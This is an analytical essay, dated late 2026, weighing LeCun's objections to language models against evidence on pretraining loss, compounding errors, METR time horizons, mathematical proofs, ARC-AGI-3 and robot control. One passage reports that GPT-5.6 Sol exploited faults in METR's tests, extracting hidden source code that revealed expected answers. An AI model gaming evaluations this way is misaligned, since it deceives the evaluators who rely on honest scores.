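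If the fall is real, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have included this among its explanations. gw calls it common knowledge in the field that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. By gw's account, OpenAI then had a new base model, known inside the company as Spud, in about March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A model good enough for the major mathematical results followed five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up pretraining at least once more, on chips it had acquired in the meantime.

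The average over the whole period supports this explanation. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15, to 0.76, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and about September 2026, an average of 0.043 a year. That is about twice METR's rate for the flat years and just over a quarter of its rate for 2026. A long delay followed by a rapid recovery would produce the same sharp bend as a real acceleration. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations have to do better. If it was a recovery, the fall should slow in 2027 once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and chips, whereas a lasting acceleration would continue.

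The two companies' curves show that pretraining resumed its progress, but neither has compute on its axis, so they can't show how much of that progress came from larger runs, better methods or better data. A rough calculation suggests that larger runs were not the whole cause. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.034, as it seems to have done between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, a fall of 0.15 would take more than four such increases. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so the later model would have needed at least 2 × 10²⁹, over 200 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The calculation relies on Karpathy's rule of thumb, one pair of models and loss figures that may not be strictly comparable, but only a very large error would remove a gap of that size. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, also thinks more efficient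 use of compute has been a very large part of the recent acceleration.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small company Magic, plots loss against training FLOP for four of Magic's models and several open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published this kind of chart. Loss is measured in bits per byte of text, so models with different tokenizers can be compared. On private code, one of Magic's models matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0.202 bits per byte with about a forty-eighth of the compute. Ten times more compute then lowered Magic's loss by 4%, to 0.194. In this case, the difference between the two companies' training recipes had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in compute, and the matching losses alone would not show how much more compute DeepSeek's model took.

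Magic has a stake in these numbers, and because it builds coding models, it may have chosen training text that suits code. Its advantage also varies by test. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is 47-fold on private code, 35-fold on research papers and 15-fold on mathematical reasoning. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it is largest on mathematics, at 127-fold. Even when results are plotted against compute, how much credit better methods get would depend on which text the company used to test its models' predictions.

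## Whether language models can reason at length and solve new problems

LeCun has argued since 2023 that better token prediction cannot be enough, because any error rate above zero will ruin a long enough answer. He has also said that LLMs mostly repeat what people already know, though he now makes an exception for mathematics and software. Experiments on long tasks test the first claim, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 test the second.

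### Errors that add up

In posts from spring 2023, copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun pictures all possible answers as a branching tree in which only some branches are correct. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer off the correct branches. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about once in 23,000 attempts. Lower error rates give these results:

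| Chance that a token goes wrong | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Length with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens |

LeCun wrote that training can reduce e, the chance of an error at each token, but cannot eliminate the problem of accumulating errors. He proposed finding models that are as fluent as LLMs but do not generate text one token at a time.

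The algebra is correct, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

The first assumption is clearly false of ordinary text, because grammar and context make many tokens easy to predict. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has only ten points where the model could make a mistake, each with a 1% chance of error. The answer is then right about 90% of the time. Independence is doubtful too, because a model that has misread a question will probably get many steps wrong, and one that has understood it may get them all right. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong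 assumption. Fridman asked whether a model might instead drift back towards the truth.

The possibility of recovering from mistakes matters most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of noticing and returning. As the answer gets longer, the chance that the model is on track at any given step levels off at about 91%. LeCun's picture of the tree makes this easy to miss. If the correct branches include those on which the model slips and then corrects itself, a slip does not take the model out of the tree, and e is much smaller than the rate at which the model makes mistakes. Miranda proposes testing which of the two formulas better fits the success rates of real systems, but has not yet reported results.

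### What a checker changes

Even if LeCun is right that a model's chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length, a program that checks the answer in blocks can keep the number of tokens needed proportional to length. With a 1% error rate per token, the model needs about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million tokens, to produce a correct 1,000-token answer if the program can check only the finished answer. If the program can check each block of 100 tokens, and the model rewrites any block that fails, a block takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole answer takes about 2,700 tokens.

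Mathematics has such programs. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. Without checking, a model would need to average no more than one mistake in every 25 million lines to have even odds of writing that many correctly. No one supposes that Claude is that accurate. It could produce the proof because it could find and fix its mistakes.

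### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Early experiments seemed to support LeCun. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers. It was right 59% of the time when both numbers had three digits and 4% of the time when both had four. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then did well on numbers of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on longer ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data and did not have a general method.

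Two years later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a similar collapse in models that reason before they answer (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). They tested the models on puzzles that could be made steadily longer, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved the small versions and failed completely at the large ones, even when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle.

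The formula shows why such a collapse is weak evidence about a model's reasoning. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will solve the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, 77% of the time. It will solve the 10-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle (4,095 moves) 2% of the time. The model seems to lose the ability to reason at around ten disks, although its method and its accuracy per move do not change.

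Alex Lawsen replied to Apple within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with Claude. The largest puzzles needed more text than the models were allowed to write. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 32,767 moves, which at five tokens a move would take over 160,000 tokens, and the limit was about 64,000. Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, and Apple marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, models could write it.

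These objections explain the most dramatic failures, but not all of them. The models went wrong on the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi even though they had plenty of room to write out the solution. Length doesn't explain everything either, since one model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in the river puzzle, which appears much less often in textbooks and on the web. That difference fits Dziri and colleagues' explanation that models do better on what they have seen before.

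### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot plan or because they cannot carry out a plan. They gave each model a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

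All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best model in the first experiment, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy below about 95.5% per step. Its error rate therefore rose as the task went on, whereas LeCun had assumed a constant rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the model's earlier answers in the conversation. When all of those answers were correct, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy at that turn dropped. They call this effect self-conditioning. Models are pretrained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. Larger models did better in long conversations, but they were just as prone to self-conditioning.

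This is a worse problem than the one LeCun described, and it comes from the feature of LLMs that he objects to, which is that they predict each token from everything written so far. However, it disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL trains a model to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation. The models' reasoning about a new turn also didn't refer to their earlier answers, which could be the whole explanation, since removing the earlier turns helped the other models too. Telling a model to check its work did not fully solve the problem.

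Written reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, could not reliably add more than six numbers from the list. Using written reasoning, and with 80% accuracy as the standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

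Models that write more before answering do much better, both on this task and on the competition mathematics OpenAI used to test o1. They should do worse if compounding errors were the main limit on LLMs. The first task is very simple, though, and Sinha and colleagues point out that success at it is necessary but far from sufficient for long real-world work.

### The length of tasks that models complete

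The evaluation group METR tests AI agents on tasks closer to real work, in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025.

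On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

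LeCun's formula can explain such growth without a leap in ability. In the table above, lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes it feasible to give answers ten times as long, but would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that benchmarks made of short questions hide progress on long tasks. LeCun used the same equation to predict that LLMs would fail. Whether he is right depends on how fast e is falling and whether e correctly describes how models fail.

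METR's data suggest that when GPT-5 failed tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it was mostly because of something it couldn't do, not because small slips accumulated. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall, but it solved about a third of the tasks on every attempt and never solved another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, then with six attempts per task, METR's usual number, it would have solved only one task in 64 every time and failed one in 64 every time.

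Astra's ability to complete long tasks depends heavily on written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without a chain of thought. The tasks differ from METR's, so this figure is only loosely comparable with METR's horizon of a working week, but the gap is very large. The no-CoT horizon was still longer than expected. The same researchers had earlier forecast that such horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", meaning that it runs some of its layers more than once for each token, which could partly explain the longer horizon.

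### Problems with the measurements

A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Models therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the recent doublings are more comparable with each other than with the early ones.

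Long horizons have also been hard to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported, and METR considered its results above that length unreliable. Cheating has also made measurement harder. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any earlier public model. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, METR (2026) reports. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

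METR designs its tasks to need no background knowledge and to have answers that a program can score, which makes them tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% chance of success, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's models could handle inside the company, and 41 times the equivalent figure at Google. Naam also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle internally grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

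In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design tests of AI ability for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were clearly below it.

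### The part of the argument that survives

LeCun's (1 − e)^n argument that autoregressive models cannot produce long, correct work has failed. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is longer and more exact than his formula would allow for a model that never repairs its errors. Latent.Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, found that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens on a single task. That is one customer's impression, and the model had help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model can keep notes and search its earlier work when its context fills up in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But people also rely on notes in long projects.

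Errors do accumulate when neither the model nor anyone else can tell that a step was wrong, so longer work is less likely to be right. For example, it may take months to discover that a research question was a bad choice, and no program can detect the mistake sooner. Models are weakest at this kind of work, although METR's results do not show whether that is because errors build up unnoticed or because the models have poor judgment from the start.

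LLMs would share this weakness with people, who also make errors that nobody catches, and with LeCun's own planned systems. Those systems would predict the next state of the world from the current one, then the state after that, so a small error in each prediction would grow over a long plan in the same way. The surviving claim is therefore a reason to want good ways of noticing errors, but it gives little reason to abandon autoregressive models in particular.

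### Whether models only retrieve

The claim that LLMs only retrieve knowledge can be hard to test because their training text is so large that almost any question resembles something in it. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind who has debated LeCun, points to models' solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. According to The Decoder, he also argues that studies of networks' internal workings suggest they develop pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. A sceptic can answer that Olympiad problems are variations on known tricks, so a problem that no one has solved is a better test.

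Even then, somebody may have solved it without most people knowing. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has kept a list of the ones AI has solved. According to Novaknown, 14 of the 32 AI solutions on his list turned out to be in earlier papers. In 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found answers that were already published. The sceptics have therefore been right about nearly half of the obscure problems on Tao's list. They are much less likely to be right about a famous problem, since specialists would know of a solution.

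### The results of autumn 2026

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. A linear operator is a rule for moving every point of a space that preserves sums and multiples. Rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis, for example, moves most points but maps the axis and the horizontal plane through the centre onto themselves. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that does not, as *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes.

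One might reasonably suspect that the model retrieved a known result, because mathematicians already knew of such operators on Banach spaces, a broader class in which lengths need not behave as they do in ordinary geometry. A careless formal proof could have established that older result but been labeled as the new one. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 computer-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. To check for this error, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced every definition in Anthropic's formal proof, confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, and ran it successfully through three independent checkers.

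Another result concerns multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations for tables with n rows. Since 1969, researchers had found faster methods that brought the exponent down to about 2.37. OpenAI's models proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, so the models were not repeating expert opinion. For tables with 10,000 rows, the new method takes roughly 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹², ignoring constant factors, which can be large. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026), OpenAI published the faster method in October and the proof that no method can beat it in November.

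In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched and bent to match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but never without a crease. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean. Mathematicians had known since 1956 that exotic spheres exist in seven dimensions, but the methods that worked there fail in four.

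Two of these three results are counterexamples. A machine could not have produced either one only by trying a great many candidates, a method that might seem to need less understanding than a proof. To show that its operator leaves no smaller closed subspace in place, the model had to rule out infinitely many subspaces at once, which takes a proof. The results on matrix multiplication and the Riemann hypothesis are not counterexamples.

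The models could not have simply retrieved these results, because there were no existing answers to retrieve. They may have recombined techniques from existing papers, and probably did in many cases, but mathematicians solve most problems that way too. If recombination can solve problems that specialists had worked on for decades, then calling it retrieval no longer identifies a limit on what LLMs can do.

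### Unfamiliar games

Models that have read a lot have an advantage in mathematics, which the ARC-AGI tests are meant to remove. François Chollet, who created the first test in 2019, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is close to the measure LeCun proposed in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win in few moves. The ARC Prize Foundation built it to test whether AI could learn something unfamiliar as efficiently as people do.

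GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when OpenAI released it in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months earlier, had scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and called this a significant qualitative change in how efficiently a model learns. OpenAI had changed two settings in the software through which Astra played, which may explain part of the difference from older models, but two general settings seem unlikely to explain most of it.

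The result bears on LeCun's complaint that AI agents cannot predict the consequences of their actions, because a player who cannot predict them wastes moves, and Astra wasted fewer than people did. Patel had also suggested that how quickly a system masters an unseen video game would be a good measure of the missing ability to learn. However, the games take place on a small grid and respond to each move at once. Astra also kept what it learned in its context and notes, without any change to its parameters. A near-perfect score therefore shows fast learning within a session, which is less than the learning over months that Patel and Sutskever have in mind.

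### Checkable answers and creative leaps

LeCun can accept all of this. He argues that mathematics and code are special because they consist of symbols and each step is either valid or not. A model can practise on millions of problems with a definite reward, and its developers can discard the failures. On this view, success in mathematics is little evidence that a model could cook dinner or run a company.

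METR's results largely support LeCun, since models do best when a program can score the answer and worst when a person has to judge it. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. But his answer requires giving up a good deal, including his 2024 claim that LLMs cannot reason by any reasonable definition, since such a definition has to include proving theorems. His remaining claim is about how far the reasoning extends beyond checkable subjects, and that boundary has been moving. ARC-AGI-3 contains no theorems and gives the player no list of rules for checking a move.

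Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind raises a different objection, arguing in a paper that LLMs cannot replace human genius because they do not make creative leaps. According to IT之家's summary of the paper, he thinks an AI system should be able to simulate a body in a virtual world to build physical intuition before it derives formulas or writes code.

The autumn's results neither confirm nor refute the first part of this. People had posed all of the problems, most of them long ago, and had already agreed on what would count as a solution. Solving them took great ingenuity, but models did not have to decide whether a new concept was worth having or a question was worth asking. Models failed to design useful tests for METR, which is some evidence that they are weaker at this, but that is one task, and the rating of Opus 5.5 suggests that the weakness is shrinking.

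The proposed remedy has less support. No one has a bodily sense of infinite-dimensional space, and a model without physical training found the operator that mathematicians had failed to find. Intuition from simulated bodies might still help in physics, where new theories often start from imagining how things move, but that would support the remedy for only one kind of discovery, not for creativity in general.

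### Search, checkers and LeCun's call for planning

The systems behind these results combine an LLM with long reinforcement learning, extended reasoning and, in many cases, a proof checker. Drafting a step of a proof, having it checked and revising it is almost exactly the kind of search LeCun has long called for. He was right that such search was needed, contrary to those who expected a bigger next-token predictor to answer everything at once. Astra's horizon is only minutes when it can't reason in writing, which shows how much it depends on that reasoning.

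But LeCun also said that a model which writes one token after another was the wrong basis for such a system, and here the evidence goes against him. The checker can only test whether a step is valid. Something else has to choose which steps to try, which is much harder. If a proof has 30 steps with 50 plausible choices at each, there are about 10⁵¹ possible proofs, too many for any computer to search. An LLM narrows these to a number that a computer can handle, in some cases with little help from a checker. Claude's paper on invariant subspaces and the Olympiad proofs of 2025 were both written in ordinary language, and people could read and confirm the paper's five-page argument.

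Companies have published little about how their internal models search, so it is unclear how much of the searching the network does and how much the software around it does. LeCun would have a stronger claim to the credit if an outside program did most of it. But if the model mostly searched by writing out ideas and rejecting them, as reasoning models do, the search was itself autoregressive generation.

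Neither possibility tests the learned world model that LeCun wants to build, because Lean's rules of logic are built in rather than learned. Nothing equivalent exists for a robot arm or a hospital ward, so a system that plans in those settings has to learn to predict the effects of its actions.

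## Whether text is enough to understand the physical world

LeCun thinks a robot trained only on text could not predict that a glass placed too close to the edge of a table will fall, because text contains too little about how the world behaves. He supports this with a calculation about young children and an example about a table.

### The four-year-old's 100 terabytes

The calculation compares the text an LLM trains on with what a child sees. In the version that IT之家 reported in November 2026, a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. That comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, or trillions of bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

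16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

The model and the child have each taken in close to 10¹⁴ bytes of data, and LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. But if the totals are that similar, a shortage of data cannot explain why the model understands less.

LeCun's figures have also changed a lot. In his 2024 interview with Fridman, he estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second and that the training text came to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which gave the child more than 50 times as much data as the model. He has since cut his estimate for vision tenfold, while developers have begun training on more text. Dina reports that at the RAISE Summit in July 2026 he still argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. That may be true, but the argument now has to depend on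 what the data contain rather than how much there is.

The number of bytes data takes up is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from it. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token, while storing a token as three bytes takes 24 bits, so a model that predicts text this well could be used to compress 60 terabytes of text to 7. Video can be compressed much further, because most of each frame repeats the one before. A high-definition film takes about 150 megabytes a second uncompressed, but streaming services send it at less than one megabyte a second. The eye also does some of this compression, since each retina has over 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million nerve fibres leading to the brain.

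LeCun answers that redundancy is what makes learning from video possible. He is right up to a point. Nobody can learn to predict random noise, which has no redundancy, whereas someone who has seen the first half of a ball's flight can predict the second. But a blank wall is even more redundant, and looking at it for an hour teaches no more than looking for a second. The byte count doesn't show how much of a child's 16,000 hours resembles the ball's flight rather than the wall.

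Video is also plentiful. People upload roughly 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, so 16,000 hours arrive in about half an hour. In an earlier interview, in 2022, Fridman asked LeCun whether YouTube held enough raw data to learn to be a cat. LeCun agreed that the amount was not the constraint, although someone would have to select the right videos. He thought researchers still lacked a method for learning from them.

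People who are blind from birth never receive the 115 terabytes, yet they reason as well as anyone else. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, takes this as a sign that sensory data is not what makes people intelligent. Their example shows that people can reason without vision, but it is weaker evidence that text is enough, because blind children still handle objects, bump into furniture and hear things fall.

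LeCun's claim about text alone does not apply to the leading models of 2026, but it is still worth testing because it implies there are simple facts that no model trained only on text could know.

### The object on the table

LeCun named one such fact in the 2022 interview. Everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that a machine trained on text would never learn it, "as powerful as it could be, your GPT 5000 or whatever it is".

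The prediction failed quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a year later GPT-4 could easily do this kind of reasoning. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al., 2023) describes harder problems that Microsoft researchers gave to an early version of GPT-4 that could not take in images. They asked it for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, to spread the weight, and resting the laptop on top of them.

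LeCun wrongly assumed that a model needs a sentence that states the rule. Many stories describe waiters carrying cups on trays or earthquakes shaking plates off shelves, and a model that has learned the rule will predict such passages better. Mechanics textbooks also explain that friction carries the object along as long as the table's acceleration stays below the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration. With a coefficient of 0.3, the object slips once the table's acceleration exceeds about 2.9 metres per second squared.

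The exact example is a poor test for later models, because transcripts of the interview are now online and LeCun's question and answer were probably in the models' training data. Describing what will happen is also easier than making it happen. To push a particular table across a room with a particular mug on it, a robot needs to judge how slippery the surface is and correct its push, and text offers little help with either.

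### Judging what a video shows

Tests that use video come closer to this, and models did far worse than people on the early ones. *Thinking in Space* (Yang et al., 2024) tested models on videos of indoor rooms, with questions about distances, directions and routes. People answered about 79% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 45%. Asking a model to reason step by step in words did not help, but having it draw up a rough map of the room improved its answers about distance. That fits LeCun's view that people solve such problems with a mental model of the scene rather than by reasoning in words.

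IntPhys 2, a test that Meta researchers published in 2025, uses pairs of realistic animated clips in which one clip breaks a basic rule of physics, such as when an object passes behind a screen and never comes out. People could almost always tell which events were possible. Most of the models tested scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

Both results predate GPT-6 Astra and its rivals, so they show how large the gap was before those models. OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra in September 2026 included computer models of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes these as a jump in spatial reasoning. Robots provided a harder test that autumn, because they fail visibly when the model controlling them misjudges a scene.

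### Language models at the controls

A robot usually runs on a policy, a network trained to turn camera images and joint positions into movements. By August 2026 Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a pretrained policy. At that point, no frontier model could control a humanoid without such a policy.

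In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times each, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then had ten scored attempts at each task in rooms it had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

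Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts. In the 2024 interview, LeCun had complained that AI systems could not learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. The simulated version had just one dish, and across all the models, it ended up in the dishwasher rack in only five of 90 attempts. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

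Simulators also simplify friction and cloth, so tests on real robots matter more. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, had GPT-6.2 Astra operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

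One of XDOF's tasks resembles LeCun's table example. A soft toy lies out of reach on a towel, and the robot has to pull the towel to bring the toy nearer. In another task, the robot has to tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. 量子位 reports that Astra clearly improved on both. Astra can now guide a real robot arm, though not reliably, using the fact that an object moves with the surface it rests on, which LeCun said no GPT would learn.

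### How far this supports language models

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines the results of many robot benchmarks into one index. In November 2026, two language models ranked first and second on it, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. This would surprise anyone who thinks next-token prediction is the wrong foundation for acting in the world.

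Performance is still low. The best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark. Including failed attempts, each finished task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model fees. At that success rate, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs $11.50. Playground calculates that within a year the model would finish nine in ten if progress continued at its pace since September, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the previous two years. The first forecast extrapolates from less than three months of data, most of it from two model releases eight days apart.

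The source of the models' skill is also unclear. They control robots by writing code, and among 21 language models, those that did better on coding tests usually did better with robots too (rank correlation 0.81). GPT-6.2 Astra is an exception, with a rating 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which on this scale means about nine times the predicted odds of beating a rival. General intelligence scores don't explain the gap either. Playground believes the leading laboratories have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but its public results can't confirm this.

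If Playground is right, the recent gains support LeCun's narrow claim that text is not enough, since developers had to add another kind of experience. The gains would also count against his broader claim that LLMs are a dead end, because the added training worked on a model that had learned mostly from text.

Speed may be a harder limit, because physical movement can require corrections within a fraction of a second, as when a cat adjusts its balance in mid-leap. A language model has to think between commands and often sends them over the internet, which causes delays that *Robot-Use Agents* describes as surmountable but real.

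### Brackets for Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind avoids most of this delay by training a model to produce movements directly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, keeps track of the overall job.

The two ran a humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Germany and Hungary. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind called this a proof of concept and did not disclose how long the attempts took or how many there were, so 96% could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. If the rate applies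 to each bracket, a kit of 20 brackets would be entirely correct only 44% of the time.

Factory work of this kind is also narrow, and the same model did less well elsewhere. In laboratory tests reported by 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate was 93% at closing a toolbox lid, 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An earlier model's rates on the same tasks were 0%, 29% and 0%.

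Robots usually need a lot of teaching to reach such levels. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges describes the standard method, in which a person guides the robot through the same task hundreds of times by remote control and engineers train a model on the recordings. He had expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. Robots with only cameras managed both after enough demonstrations, and he admits he "wildly underestimated" them.

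### Teenagers, cats and driverless cars

LeCun's standard for comparison is a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours. In the 2022 interview, he used the example of driving beside a cliff to show how much prior knowledge helps. A person can foresee that turning the wheel towards the edge would send the car over, while a system that learns purely by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times before it learned not to.

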